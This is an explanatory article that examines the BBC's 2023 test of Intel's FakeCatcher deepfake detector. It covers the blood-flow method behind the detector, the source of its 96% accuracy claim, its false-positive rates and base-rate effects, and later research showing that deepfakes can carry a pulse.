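# The BBC's 2023 test of Intel's FakeCatcher deepfake detector

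## What did Intel say FakeCatcher could do, and how does it work?

FakeCatcher is software that sorts videos of faces into real and fake by looking for signs of blood flow in the skin. The American chipmaker Intel announced it in November 2022 and said it was 96% accurate. In July 2023 the BBC tested it on a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden for *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*. The software caught all but one of the fakes, but it labelled genuine videos as fake several times.

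A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they didn't. Many deepfakes replace the whole face, but a lip-synced fake replaces only the mouth and voice in a real video. The BBC mostly chose lip-synced fakes.

A false positive is a real video that a detector labels fake, and a false negative is a fake video that it labels real. Accuracy is the share of all test videos, real and fake, that the detector labels correctly, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. A detector with 96% accuracy, tested on 100 real videos and 100 fakes, makes eight mistakes. All eight could be false positives, in which case it catches every fake but rejects eight real videos, or all eight could be fakes it misses. Some of the first press reports overlooked this distinction. Gizmodo, in *Intel Says Its Deepfake Detector Has 96%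 Accuracy*, told readers that FakeCatcher could spot a deepfake 96% of the time, which is a claim about fakes only.

### The announcement

In its release of 14 November 2022, Intel called its platform the world's first real-time deepfake detector, with results "in milliseconds" and 96% accuracy. It said other detection apps made people upload a video and then wait hours. FakeCatcher runs on a server, and users reach it through a web page. One platform with Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors could handle up to 72 video streams at once. Intel said social media platforms could use it to stop people from uploading harmful deepfakes, news organisations could use it to avoid spreading manipulated videos by accident, and nonprofits could use it to offer detection to everyone.

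Ilke Demir, the Intel Labs researcher who led the work, told the Egyptian Gazette, in *Intel's Ilke Demir sheds light on fight against deepfakes with FakeCatcher* (2023), that "milliseconds" meant 30 frames per second after a first segment of 64 frames. Video usually plays at 30 frames per second, so the software needs a little over two seconds of video before it can give any result, and then keeps pace with playback.

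Intel's release does not identify the test set behind the 96% figure or give a false-positive rate. A social media platform that blocked uploads based on the software's results would need that rate, because each false positive would stop somebody from posting a genuine video. Analysts noticed similar gaps within days. In TechTarget's *Intel deepfake detector raises questions*, Darin Stewart of Gartner and Rowan Curran of Forrester could not tell whether the detector would work on a face in profile, in poor light or across skin colours. Intel replied that tests on a sample dataset had shown no significant difference between genders or skin colours, and that the detector had proved mostly accurate on deepfakes "in the wild", meaning videos collected from the internet.

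The release exists in two versions that credit FakeCatcher differently. In the original, which TechPowerUp reprinted in *Intel Introduces Real-Time Deepfake Detector* (2022) on the day of the launch, Intel announced that it "has developed FakeCatcher" and credited nobody outside the company. A day later Intel changed "developed" to "productized" and added that Demir had designed the detector with Umur Ciftci of the State University of New York at Binghamton, but left the performance claims unchanged. According to an editor's note, the update was meant to describe the collaboration better.

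The second version is fairer about authorship. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) set out the method three years before the launch, and two of the three authors worked at Binghamton. The university system's research foundation received a patent on the method in June 2023, according to Trea's *Lijun Yin*, a page of patent records. "Productized" may have been slightly early, though. That same month, Demir told the Egyptian Gazette that FakeCatcher was ready for customers and that potential users had shown interest "for productization", but she named no customer.

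### From skin colour to a verdict

Photoplethysmography, or PPG, measures blood flow with light. Each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels under the skin, slightly changing how the skin absorbs and reflects light. The change in colour is too small for people to see, but a camera records it. Medical researchers learned to extract this signal from ordinary video to monitor patients less invasively. Demir told ITPro, in *How Intel's FakeCatcher hopes to eradicate real-time deepfakes*, that an MIT paper on finding blood flow in videos had given her the idea of using the signal against deepfakes.

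Ciftci and colleagues first measured PPG at three places, the two cheeks and the middle of the face, and gave statistics of these signals to a conventional classifier. It produced more false positives than false negatives because camera movement, head movement and uneven light had corrupted the signal in real videos. Such disturbances tend to affect one part of the face at a time, so the researchers reasoned that many small patches would work better than three large ones. The signals from most patches would still agree even if a shadow spoiled a few.

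1. Face-tracking software finds the face in each frame and marks its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the mouth.
2. The program takes the middle region of the face, cuts it into triangles and maps these onto a flat rectangle. A given spot on the skin then keeps the same place in the rectangle when the head moves. The program divides the rectangle into 32 equal patches.
3. For each patch it computes a PPG signal over a segment of 128 frames, or about four seconds. It uses chrominance (roughly, the balance between colours as opposed to their brightness), which holds up better when the lighting changes.
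4. It rescales the values to run from 0 to 255, like the pixels of a greyscale picture, and stacks the 32 signals. This gives an image with one row for each patch and one column for each frame, which the authors call a PPG map.
5. It works out the frequency spectrum of each patch's signal, that is, how much of the fluctuation is slow and how much is fast. The 32 spectra join the 32 signals in the same image, which is now 128 by 64.
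6. A convolutional neural network, a type of network that learns to recognise patterns in images, classifies the map as real or fake. It is small, with three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones.

These steps produce a result for each segment, which must then be combined into one for the whole video. The simplest method is a majority vote among the segments. The researchers preferred to use the probability that the classifier assigns to each segment, so that a few seconds of sudden movement, on which the classifier is unsure, would count for less. Longer clips help because correct results from some segments can outweigh an error in another. A twenty-second clip at 30 frames per second contains four full segments, whereas a two-second clip has only 60 frames, less than half a segment.

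A single heart drives the blood flow in the whole face, so in a real video the signals from different patches should rise and fall together and keep a steady character from one moment to the next. The paper calls these properties spatial coherence and temporal consistency. A program that generates faces learns to make frames that look right, which it can do without reproducing a colour rhythm that no viewer will notice. The paper compares the signal to a mark on a banknote, which a forger cannot copy without knowing how the stamp works. Most detectors look for flaws in fakes, and those flaws vary between generators. FakeCatcher looks for a property of real videos instead, so its designers hoped it would also work on fakes from generators it had not been trained on.

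The BBC reported Demir as saying that the faces in deepfakes do not give out these signals. The paper makes a narrower claim. Ciftci and colleagues extracted PPG signals from fake videos too, and even computed heart rates from them, but the signals agreed less well than those in real videos. The researchers deliberately left out several of the cleaning steps that a heart-rate monitor needs, because the "noise" those steps remove can contain traces of the generator. Demir explained on an Intel podcast that a shadow or a camera setting can disturb the signal too much for an exact heart rate, and that the detector relies only on consistency across the face.

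If agreement among the patches marks a video as real, then a real video that has lost that agreement looks like a fake. Demir told ITPro that constantly changing light makes the colours hard to measure, and that accuracy had dropped on compressed videos when the team trained the model only on uncompressed ones. She said that adding compressed videos to the training set brought accuracy back to about the original level. The software also ignores sound, so it cannot detect a fake that alters only the voice.

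Intel also argued that forgers would struggle to train a generator to fool the detector. Generators normally improve through backpropagation, in which the training program calculates how each small change to the generator would alter a score, then adjusts the generator accordingly. This requires the score to be differentiable, meaning that the effect of such changes can be calculated. Demir told VentureBeat, in *Intel unveils real-time deepfake detector, claims 96% accuracy rate*, that the PPG extraction is not differentiable, and that approximating it would take huge PPG datasets, whereas the existing ones cover 30 or 40 people. This seems a fair account of the difficulty in 2022, but it doesn't prove that forgers could never overcome it. The paper itself outlines a generator that would learn to imitate biological signals, and acknowledges that its arrival would put "an expiration date on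 this work".

### The eyes, and what was in the product

Demir told the BBC that a second cue is the direction of the eyes. When people look at something, their two lines of sight meet there. In deepfakes, she said, the eyes diverge "like googly eyes".

Demir and Çiftçi (2021) had built a detector on this observation in *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?*. Their program estimates the centre of each pupil and the direction of each eye, extends a ray from each, and looks for the point where the two rays meet or come closest. In a real video, that point should lie in front of the face, with little or no gap between the rays. In a fake, a slight distortion of a pupil can make the rays miss each other entirely. The program also measures the size and colour of the irises and pupils and the symmetry between left and right, tracks all of these over 32 frames, and passes the results to a small neural network.

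Its accuracy depended heavily on the videos. It reached 99.27% on DeeperForensics, 92.48% on FaceForensics++ and 88.35% on Celeb-DF, three datasets whose fakes researchers had generated, but 80% on fakes collected in the wild. Intel's summary of the research includes only the two highest figures. Accuracy fell to about 57% and 60% on fakes from two methods in FaceForensics++ that do not modify the eyes, where random guessing would give 50% on equal numbers of real and fake videos. Lip-synced fakes do not modify the eyes either, so analysing gaze probably does little to help detect the kind of fake that the BBC mostly used.

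Demir and Çiftçi found that their gaze detector and FakeCatcher failed on different videos, so they proposed combining detectors. In one example, heavy make-up spoiled the PPG signal and led FakeCatcher to label a real video fake, while the gaze detector classified it correctly.

It is unclear whether FakeCatcher also analysed eye movement by the time of the BBC's visit. The BBC wrote that it did, and AI Business, in *Intel Labs*, had reported the same at the launch. Most other accounts treat gaze detection as separate from FakeCatcher. Demir told VentureBeat that it was among several detectors still in development, and that the eventual aim was to combine them all. According to SoS-VO's *Detection Stays One Step Ahead of Deepfakes—for Now*, a summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the platform launched with FakeCatcher alone and would add other methods later. In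 August 2023, Computer Vision News, in *Real-time Deepfake Detection Platform* (2023), still described FakeCatcher as the blood-flow detector and gaze detection as the work of other detectors from the same team. Most likely, the name FakeCatcher and the 96% figure refer only to blood-flow detection, though the demonstration that the BBC saw may have included more.

In 2023, Intel did not publish exactly how the product was built. Demir told VentureBeat that it collects PPG signals from 32 locations on the face, makes maps of their temporal and spectral components, and classifies the maps with a convolutional network, which closely matches the paper. Intel's promotional video *Certified Human* also cites the paper as the source of the technology. The accounts differ on the length of a segment, which is 128 frames in the paper's best configuration, 64 in the Egyptian Gazette interview and either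 of the two in ITPro. The paper is therefore the best guide to what the BBC tested, but not a specification of it. Intel could have trained the network on different videos or changed the threshold at which a video counts as fake. Either change would alter the balance between false positives and false negatives without changing the company's public description.

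## Where does the 96% figure come from?

The figure most likely comes from the FakeCatcher paper. In the abstract, Ciftci and colleagues report 96% accuracy on FaceForensics, a research dataset of real and altered face videos. Neither Intel's announcement nor its promotional page names a dataset, so the link is an inference from the matching number.

Other evidence also suggests that the 96% figure comes from the paper. Bair (2022), in *Intel and Intel Labs Develop New AI Methods to Restore Trust*, wrote eight months before the launch that Intel had already put the FakeCatcher algorithms on its Xeon processors, and listed the paper as related reading. Bair also gave accuracies for the team's other detectors, none of which was 96%. When the BBC visited, Intel cited a second figure, a 91% success rate in a "wild" test. The paper's abstract reports 96% on FaceForensics and, in the same sentence,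 91.07% on videos the researchers had collected in the wild.

The match isn't conclusive, because a few other results in the paper round to 96%, and Intel may have run new tests on the finished product and got the same number. If the figure comes from the paper, it was more than two years old at the launch, since the journal accepted the final manuscript in July 2020.

### What the detector had to do

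All the fakes in FaceForensics come from one program, Face2Face, which dates from 2016. It reconstructs the face in a video and reshapes it to match a second person's expressions. Ciftci and colleagues trained their network on 60% of the videos and tested it on the other 40%, so the training data included many fakes made with the same program as those in the test.

The first classifier, which used only three regions of the face, labelled 82.55% of the FaceForensics videos correctly. The network that reads PPG maps labelled 94.26% of 128-frame segments correctly, and combining the segments of each video raised accuracy to 96%. With 180-frame segments, accuracy on whole videos was 93.33%, so the published figure is the higher of the two.

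The abstract also contains a higher figure, 99.39%, which Intel did not use. That figure is for an easier task, in which the program receives a real video and a fake made from it and only has to decide which is which. A platform that checks uploads rarely has the original for comparison, so Intel was right to leave the figure out.

Ciftci and colleagues also tested the network on other datasets. FaceForensics++, the successor to FaceForensics, contains four fakes for each real video, each from a different generator. The fakes in Celeb-DF are face swaps among 59 celebrities, also all made with a single method. Its makers called it "insufficient" for judging how well detectors generalise in *Celeb-DF++* (2025). Of the four datasets, only the one Ciftci and colleagues collected themselves has fakes from a wide mix of sources.

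| Dataset | Accuracy, all videos | Accuracy, real videos | Accuracy, fake videos | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics | 96% | 94.24% | 97.75% | about 6% |
| FaceForensics++ | 94.65% | 88.25% | 96.25% | about 12% |
| Authors' own set | 91.07% | 85.26% | 96.89% | about 15% |
| Celeb-DF | 91.50% | 76.40% | 99.41% | about 24% |

### What a single figure hides

The false-positive rate in the last column is 100% minus the accuracy on real videos. From FaceForensics to Celeb-DF, overall accuracy falls by less than five points, but the false-positive rate quadruples. The detector catches a larger share of the fakes in Celeb-DF, which partly offsets its mistakes on real videos in the overall accuracy.

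According to *Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey of detection methods, the official Celeb-DF test set contains 178 real videos and 340 fakes. The paper's percentages then correspond to 42 real videos labelled fake and two fakes labelled real. Somebody who knew only the overall accuracy of 91.5% might expect about 15 real videos to be labelled fake. However, according to the survey, most earlier detectors had done badly on this test set because its fakes have few visible flaws.

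Overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of test videos that are fake. The 94.65% figure for FaceForensics++ is based on four fakes for every real video. With the same error rates, the detector would have scored 92.25% if half the videos had been real, and about 88% on Celeb-DF with the same even split. A program that labelled every video fake would score 80% on FaceForensics++ and 66% on the Celeb-DF test set, even though it would get every real video wrong.

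Ciftci and colleagues published the accuracy for each class and noted "a slight general tendency of creating false positives". Their full table also breaks FaceForensics++ down by generator and adds another dataset, and in all nine rows the detector does worse on real videos than on fakes. "Slight" is fair for some rows. The gap is less than one point for the Face2Face fakes in FaceForensics++ and the matching real videos, but 23 points for Celeb-DF.

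The researchers again blame movement and lighting for the false positives. They add that combining segments, using the frequency spectra and choosing a suitable segment length cancel these effects. But the detector that produced the accuracies in the table already does all of this, so its false positives occurred despite these steps.

For Celeb-DF, they also cite class imbalance as an explanation. The *Celeb-DF* dataset page (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists 890 real videos and 5,639 fakes, about six fakes per real video. Without the official test videos, the remaining training material has more than seven fakes per real video. A network trained on this mixture learns that "fake" is usually the right answer and tends to give it when the signal is unclear. The test set has fewer than two fakes per real video, but fakes still make up most of the overall score. The imbalance therefore probably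 caused some of the false positives and also made them less visible in the accuracy figure.

Something similar may have happened with FaceForensics++. When Ciftci and colleagues used fakes from one generator at a time, accuracy on real videos was between 93% and 96% for three of the generators and 86.75% for the fourth. With all four combined, there were four times as many fakes as real videos, and accuracy on real videos was 88.25%. But imbalance can't fully explain the false positives. In their own dataset, the overall accuracy is the simple average of the accuracies on real and fake videos, which suggests the dataset had about as many real videos as fakes, and the false-positive rate was still about 15%.

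### When training and test videos differ

According to the abstract, FakeCatcher "does not depend on the source, generator, or properties of the fake content". The paper's two relevant groups of experiments only partly support this claim.

In the first, Ciftci and colleagues left each of the four FaceForensics++ generators out of the training videos in turn, then tested the network on 400 fakes from the omitted generator and 400 real videos. It scored 95.25% on Face2Face, 96.25% on FaceSwap and 93.75% on Deepfakes (the name of a particular program), about the same as in the ordinary tests. On NeuralTextures, however, it scored 81.25%, against 89.12% in the ordinary test. The researchers attributed this to NeuralTextures being "an inherently different generative model". That may well be true, but new forgery software will often use a model that differs from older ones.

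These tests changed the generator, but much else stayed the same because all the videos came from the same collection. In the second group of experiments, the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, so the people, cameras, lighting and compression changed as well. When they trained the network on FaceForensics and tested it on their own in-the-wild set, accuracy was only 67.61%.

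This result matters most for Intel's figure because it shows how a network trained on the dataset behind the 96% performed on videos from the internet. Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, told the BBC that he doubted the relevance of Intel's statistics to the real world, though not the statistics themselves, and the paper already contained evidence to support that doubt.

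The other eight pairings had higher accuracies, from 80.60% to 97.92%. The highest came from training on FaceForensics++ and testing on UADFV, whose fakes were all made with one program, FakeApp. The remaining seven were between 80% and 87%, and some of these may overstate the detector's ability. The lowest, 80.60%, came from training on the authors' own dataset and testing on FaceForensics++. If that test kept FaceForensics++'s ratio of four fakes to each real video, labelling every video fake would have scored 80%.

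Ciftci and colleagues reasonably concluded from the comparison that variety in the training videos matters more than quantity. Their own in-the-wild set is only about 5% of the size of FaceForensics, yet a network trained on it and tested on FaceForensics scored 86.34%, almost 19 points more than one trained on FaceForensics and tested on their set. Training on the more varied FaceForensics++ instead of FaceForensics raised accuracy on the in-the-wild set from 67.61% to 84.51%. The poor result is therefore not a fixed limit of the method, and Intel could have avoided much of the drop by training its product on a broad mixture of videos, but it did not disclose what it used.

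But this lesson is hard to reconcile with the claim of independence. If the network had learned only what blood flow looks like in a real face, the choice of fakes it trained on should not have mattered so much. It probably also learned traces of particular generators and features of particular collections. The researchers had deliberately kept some of the generators' noise in the signals, so it would not be surprising if the network used it.

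### The 91% "wild" result

The paper's 91.07% seems a better guide to everyday use than the 96%, because it comes from videos that vary in resolution, compression, lighting, movement, make-up and much else. Ciftci and colleagues gathered them from news articles, forums, apps and research presentations. They trained the network on part of this collection and tested it on the rest, so it benefited from training on similarly varied videos.

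But the set is small, and accounts of its size differ. The BBC reported that Intel had put together 140 fake videos and their real counterparts, which would make about 280 videos. On their dataset page, Ciftci and colleagues count 142 videos in total, running 32 minutes, and say they matched fakes with originals "when possible". The percentages in the paper fit the smaller total. The three accuracies for networks trained on other data and tested on this set, 67.61%, 82.39% and 84.51%, correspond to 96, 117 and 120 correct answers out of 142. Somebody at Intel or the BBC probably mistook the total number of videos for the number of fakes. Intel could have enlarged the set by 2023, but then it would be a coincidence that the success rate was still 91%.

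The 91.07% comes from even fewer videos. The researchers used 60% of the set for training, which leaves about 57 videos for the test. They don't state the exact number, but 51 correct answers out of 56 would give 91.07%, and every other accuracy they report for whole videos in this split is also a multiple of 1/56. If the test set had 56 videos, the detector made five mistakes. The class accuracies can't show how many were false positives, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of videos in a test set of 56.

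A result based on 56 videos is imprecise. For 51 correct out of 56, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 81% to 96%. Such an interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Both the interval and the count of five mistakes are estimates from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper. Because the range is so wide, the "wild" result alone can't establish whether the detector did worse on these videos than on FaceForensics. When the segments were 180 frames instead of 128, just three more mistakes lowered accuracy on the same set to 85.71%.

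The interval also depends on the test videos being a random sample of those the detector will be used on. Ciftci and colleagues chose the videos themselves, and many of the fakes share a scene with a real video in the set, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 67.61% result has the same weakness, but it is based on all 142 videos. Its interval runs from about 60% to 75%, far below 96%.

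## What did the BBC find, and does Intel's answer meet it?

James Clayton, the BBC's North America technology reporter, met Demir at Intel's offices in Silicon Valley, and Intel agreed to let him try FakeCatcher. The test used a dozen or so clips of Trump and Biden, some real and some deepfakes made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The software missed only one fake but labelled several real videos fake. The BBC concluded that the technology had potential but still had "a way to go".

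The BBC did not publish how many real clips it used, how many the software got wrong, a list of the clips or their scores. Neither the BBC nor Intel disclosed the threshold for labelling a video fake. The page for the accompanying video, *Real or fake?*, adds only a short description. Readers therefore cannot calculate a false-positive rate from the published account. Suppose there were twelve clips, half of them real, and "several" means three. FakeCatcher would then have got eight of the twelve right, or 67%, with a false-positive rate of 50%. The true numbers may differ, but these fit the BBC's description and are useful for the calculations below.

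### The clips

The fakes probably came from the Presidential Deepfakes Dataset, which the MIT Media Lab released in 2021. The BBC did not name its source, so this is an inference, but the dataset comes from MIT, shows only Trump and Biden, and contains lip-synced fakes. In *The Presidential Deepfakes Dataset*, Sankaranarayanan, Groh and colleagues describe 32 clips, 16 of each president, half of them fake. They took the videos from YouTube, wrote false statements in each president's style and had voice actors read them. They then used a program called Wav2Lip to match the mouth movements to the new words.

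Matt Groh, the outside expert in the BBC's report, is one of the dataset's two lead authors. If the inference is right, the BBC tested FakeCatcher on fakes that Groh had helped to make and did not tell its readers, though this connection doesn't weaken his criticism of Intel.

In most respects these clips should have suited FakeCatcher. Each lasts 15 to 30 seconds at 30 frames per second, enough for three to seven full segments of 128 frames. The president speaks alone, his face stays visible and the same size, and the camera hardly moves. The resolution is modest, at 854 by 480 pixels. The BBC could have found its real clips elsewhere, but if they came from the same dataset, short length and camera movement can't explain the false positives, though poor picture quality might.

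In a similar test, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the winning detector from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a competition with more than 2,000 entries, on 32 clips. It got 22 right, 14 of the 16 Biden clips but only eight of the 16 Trump clips. It missed seven of the 16 fakes and wrongly flagged three of the 16 real clips as fake. FakeCatcher seems to have done better on fakes and worse on real videos, though it was tested on far fewer clips.

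In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested people on the same speeches. The 501 recruited participants, who knew that half the speeches were fake, were right 86% of the time on video with sound and 64% of the time on silent video without subtitles.

The BBC complained that some of the videos FakeCatcher labelled fake were "fairly obviously real" to anyone listening to the voice. The complaint is a useful warning to customers, but FakeCatcher ignores sound, so it is fairer to compare it with people watching in silence, who scored 64%. With the assumed counts, FakeCatcher scored about the same, at 67%. The voice is also becoming a less reliable clue. In a later experiment with improved fakes, Groh and colleagues found that participants recognised 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor but only 72%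 of those with a computer-generated voice.

### Why real videos looked fake

The BBC explained that the more pixelated a video is, the harder it is to pick up blood flow. An experiment in the FakeCatcher paper supports this. Ciftci and colleagues blurred the videos in the Celeb-DF dataset by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the square of pixels around it. Accuracy barely changed with a 3-by-3-pixel square, from 91.50% to 91.31%, but fell to 85.13% at 7 by 7, 70.84% at 9 by 9 and 65.44% at 11 by 11.

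The researchers argued that such heavy blurring changes an image so much that its authenticity no longer matters. This argument is hard to accept for news, where a blurry phone video may be the only record of an event.

The lowest accuracy, 65.44%, corresponds to 339 correct answers on the official Celeb-DF test set, one fewer than a program would get by answering "fake" every time. Ciftci and colleagues did not publish separate accuracies for real and fake videos after blurring, so other combinations of mistakes are possible. But their detector already leaned towards "fake" on this dataset, and the most likely explanation is that it labelled nearly every heavily blurred video fake. If so, poor picture quality mainly makes the detector label real videos fake, while it still catches fakes, which is the pattern the BBC saw.

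Blurring differs slightly from pixelation and compression, but all three can destroy the small colour differences that the detector measures. Demir had said that training on compressed videos restored accuracy, so the weakness may be partly fixable, but the product the BBC tested evidently still had trouble.

The false positives may also have causes other than picture quality. A politician at a lectern may turn his head, wear heavy make-up or stand in the flash of press cameras, all of which can disturb the PPG signal. Nobody can say which of these factors mattered without the list of clips. Ciftci and colleagues' own blurring experiment and the BBC's false positives both count against their broad claim that the agreement between PPG signals in real videos survives changes in lighting, resolution and compression.

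The fakes that FakeCatcher caught are harder to interpret than the real videos it got wrong. Wav2Lip masks the lower half of the face and redraws it (*Mask-Free Audio-driven Talking Face Generation for Enhanced Visual Quality and Identity Preservation*, 2025). The upper half still shows the real president, with any trace of his pulse that survived in the original video. Catching such a fake therefore doesn't prove that the software detected a missing pulse.

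One explanation, favourable to Intel, is that the signal from the skin Wav2Lip had redrawn did not match the signal from the skin it had left alone. FakeCatcher looks for this kind of mismatch. Alternatively, editing the video and saving it again may have degraded the signal across the whole face, and the software may then have given the answer it tends to give for poor videos. The BBC's result fits both explanations. A tester could distinguish them by saving the untouched original of each fake again at the same quality and checking whether the software still labelled it fake.

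A detector that labels most clips fake will catch most fakes even if it is guessing. With the assumed counts, FakeCatcher labelled eight of the twelve clips fake, five of them correctly. If it had assigned those eight labels at random, it would still have caught at least five of the six fakes about 27% of the time. The BBC's test is therefore weak evidence that FakeCatcher could tell fake clips from real ones at all. The paper's much larger tests are better evidence that it could, at least on videos like those it was trained on.

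### Is a false positive only a warning?

When the BBC suggested to Demir that false positives could cause real problems, she distinguished between "verifying something as fake" and saying "be careful, this may be fake", and said the two are weighted differently. The BBC took her to mean that the system is deliberately cautious, because flagging some real videos is better than missing a fake.

This is a reasonable position, because it makes sense to accept many false positives if a missed fake does much more harm. Someone who receives an unnecessary warning loses a few minutes checking the video, whereas a broadcaster that trusts a missed fake may show it to millions. The BBC opened its report with a deepfake from March 2022 in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. That video was crude, but a convincing version could have led to deaths.

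Demir's argument predates the BBC's test. Ciftci and colleagues had already written that false positives would be preferable to false negatives in monitoring systems when people check the flagged videos afterwards, as long as the false positives don't overwhelm those reviewers.

Whether this condition holds depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among all the videos a detector checks. If a platform checks 10,000 videos and 1% are fake, a detector with the same accuracies for fake and real videos as in the paper's "wild" set would catch about 97 of the 100 fakes. It would also flag about 1,459 of the 9,900 real videos, so only 6% of its warnings would be right. At five minutes per flagged video, reviewers would need about 130 hours to find those 97 fakes.

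| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,845 | 737 | 87% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 969 | 1,327 | 42% |
| 100 (1%) | 97 | 1,459 | 6% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 10 | 1,473 | 0.7% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Most of its warnings are right when half the videos are fake, as in many research tests and perhaps the BBC's, but nearly all are wrong on a platform where fakes are rare. The exact numbers are only illustrative because the paper's accuracies for real and fake videos come from a small test, but even with a somewhat better detector, most warnings on such a platform would be wrong. At the 6% false-positive rate from FaceForensics, the dataset behind the 96% figure, about 15% of warnings would be right if 1% of videos were fake.

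A realistic base rate is hard to choose. Groh and colleagues cite estimates that false news makes up a fraction of a percent of all news, though false news and deepfakes are different. A social media platform that scans every upload is probably nearer the bottom of the table, while a newsroom that checks only videos it already finds suspicious may be nearer the top.

Demir's answer works quite well for a newsroom. Even if only 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, the software flags about 1,556 for a closer look and passes the other 8,444, of which only about three are fake. If journalists respond to a warning by phoning the source, a false alarm does little harm.

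But at the launch, Intel said FakeCatcher could "instantly detect whether a video is real or fake", and suggested that platforms use it to prevent uploads, not only to choose which videos to check. Demir repeated both points to the Egyptian Gazette on 1 June 2023, a few weeks before the BBC's report, without mentioning a more cautious kind of result. Blocking a post goes well beyond telling somebody to be careful. If nobody reviews the decision, the condition in the paper is not met, and in the 1% example the platform would block 15 real videos for every fake.

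Demir's answer is also hard to reconcile with the 96% accuracy figure. A more cautious threshold changes the accuracy as well as the balance between the two kinds of mistake. If Intel had made the product more cautious than the version in the paper, it needed to measure the accuracy again. Otherwise, the false positives were more a weakness of the method than a choice. In August 2023, Computer Vision News was still quoting Demir's 96% figure without a false-positive rate.

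The Global Investigative Journalism Network cautions reporters that a detector's probability or yes-or-no answer is hard to interpret unless they know what the tool was trained to detect, on which data, and how recently. Intel could have helped users judge FakeCatcher's warnings by publishing its false-positive rate at several thresholds. It could also have added a third answer, such as "this video is too pixelated to judge", for videos in which the software cannot read the blood flow. For a poor-quality but genuine clip, that answer would have been more accurate than "this may be fake" and would not have cast doubt on the person in it.

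### How much a dozen clips can prove

The BBC's test was very small, but even a small test can count against a claim if its result would be unlikely were the claim true. Suppose again that FakeCatcher flagged three of six real clips. If its true false-positive rate were 6%, as on FaceForensics, the chance of three or more false positives would be about 0.3%. At 15%, the rate on the "wild" set, the chance would be about 4.5%, and at 24%, the rate on Celeb-DF, it would be about 15%.

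With these counts, the result is hard to reconcile with the rate behind Intel's headline figure, less so with the "wild" rate, and not very surprising at the Celeb-DF rate. The sample is too small to estimate the rate itself precisely, since three out of six gives a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 88%. The conclusion also depends on what "several" means. If the software flagged only two of the six, the chance of at least that many rises to about 4% at the headline rate and 22% at the "wild" rate.

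The missed fake is even weaker evidence. A detector that catches 97% of fakes would miss at least one out of six about 17% of the time, so one miss is no reason to doubt Intel's claims about catching them.

These calculations all assume, wrongly, that the clips were a random sample of the videos FakeCatcher would be used on. The BBC chose them, and a reporter testing a product has good reason to include difficult ones. The clips also showed only two men, and several may have had the same lighting, make-up or compression. A single problem could then have caused errors on several clips, which would make three false positives more likely than calculated. The test is good evidence that FakeCatcher could fail on ordinary political footage, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often it would.

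Groh's own research gave him grounds, independent of the BBC's clips, to doubt that Intel's figures would carry over to real use. The winner of the DeepFake Detection Challenge had trained on 128,154 videos, mostly of unknown people in nondescript places, and still got ten of the 32 presidential clips wrong. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also cite an earlier detector that, with its false-positive rate held at 1%, caught 86% of face-swap videos of Elizabeth Warren but only 31% of those of Donald Trump, a difference that an average over many people would have hidden.

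Intel told the BBC that it had tested FakeCatcher rigorously. Groh and other researchers replied that a company should not set its own test, and asked for independent analysis. "I would love to evaluate these systems," Groh said. An independent audit would have to be far larger than the BBC's test. To measure a false-positive rate of around 6% to within two percentage points, an auditor would need about 520 real videos, and several times as many to compare different speakers or levels of picture quality. The auditor would also have to choose the videos without Intel's help and set the threshold before testing them.

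## Have later tests found the same gap between claims and performance?

Later tests have mostly found the same gap. FakeCatcher itself seems not to have had the kind of public audit Groh wanted, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested other detectors, some of them commercial, on far more videos than the BBC had used. Most of these detectors did much worse than in earlier tests. A group in Berlin also showed that some deepfakes do have a pulse.

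### Deepfakes with a heartbeat

For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), Seibold and colleagues filmed twelve people in a studio under even light and recorded the pulse of some of them with medical sensors. They made 858 face swaps with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a face and rebuilds it as someone else's, and 32 more with DeepFaceLive, a program that swaps faces in real time. Each fake copied the head movements and expressions in a genuine recording, called the driver video.

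To estimate heart rate, the researchers aligned the face in every frame, averaged its colour, and kept only fluctuations at 42 to 180 beats per minute. They did the same for two patches of the background and subtracted the result, so that camera noise and compression would not be mistaken for a pulse. In the genuine videos, the estimate differed from the sensor reading by an average of 1.80 beats per minute.

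The fakes kept the pulse of the person in the driver video. On average, the heart rate in a fake differed from that person's sensor reading by 1.85 beats per minute for the autoencoder fakes and 3.24 for the DeepFaceLive ones. The heart rates also tended to rise and fall together. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median correlation between fake and driver was 0.55 for the autoencoder and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive.

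A detector that only checks whether a face has a pulse would therefore accept these fakes as real. The result contradicts the explanation the BBC attributed to Demir, that deepfake faces give out no such signals. It is weaker evidence against FakeCatcher's actual method, which compares signals across the face. Seibold and colleagues averaged the signal over the whole face, so their main result can't show whether signals from different parts of the face agreed with each other.

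The researchers did try local signals in a preliminary experiment. They trained a network on maps of blood flow from some of their videos, and it reached an AUC of 0.874. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is encouraging, but the videos came from the same studio, and the researchers reported no false-positive rate.

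Seibold and colleagues also question whether detectors like FakeCatcher measure blood flow. They point out that Ciftci and colleagues separated real videos from fakes better with fluctuations of 4.68 to 15 per second than with those in the range of a human heartbeat. Even 4.68 per second would be a pulse of about 280 beats per minute. FakeCatcher might therefore still detect a fake with an inherited heartbeat, but only because it relies partly on other traces, which a new generator may not leave.

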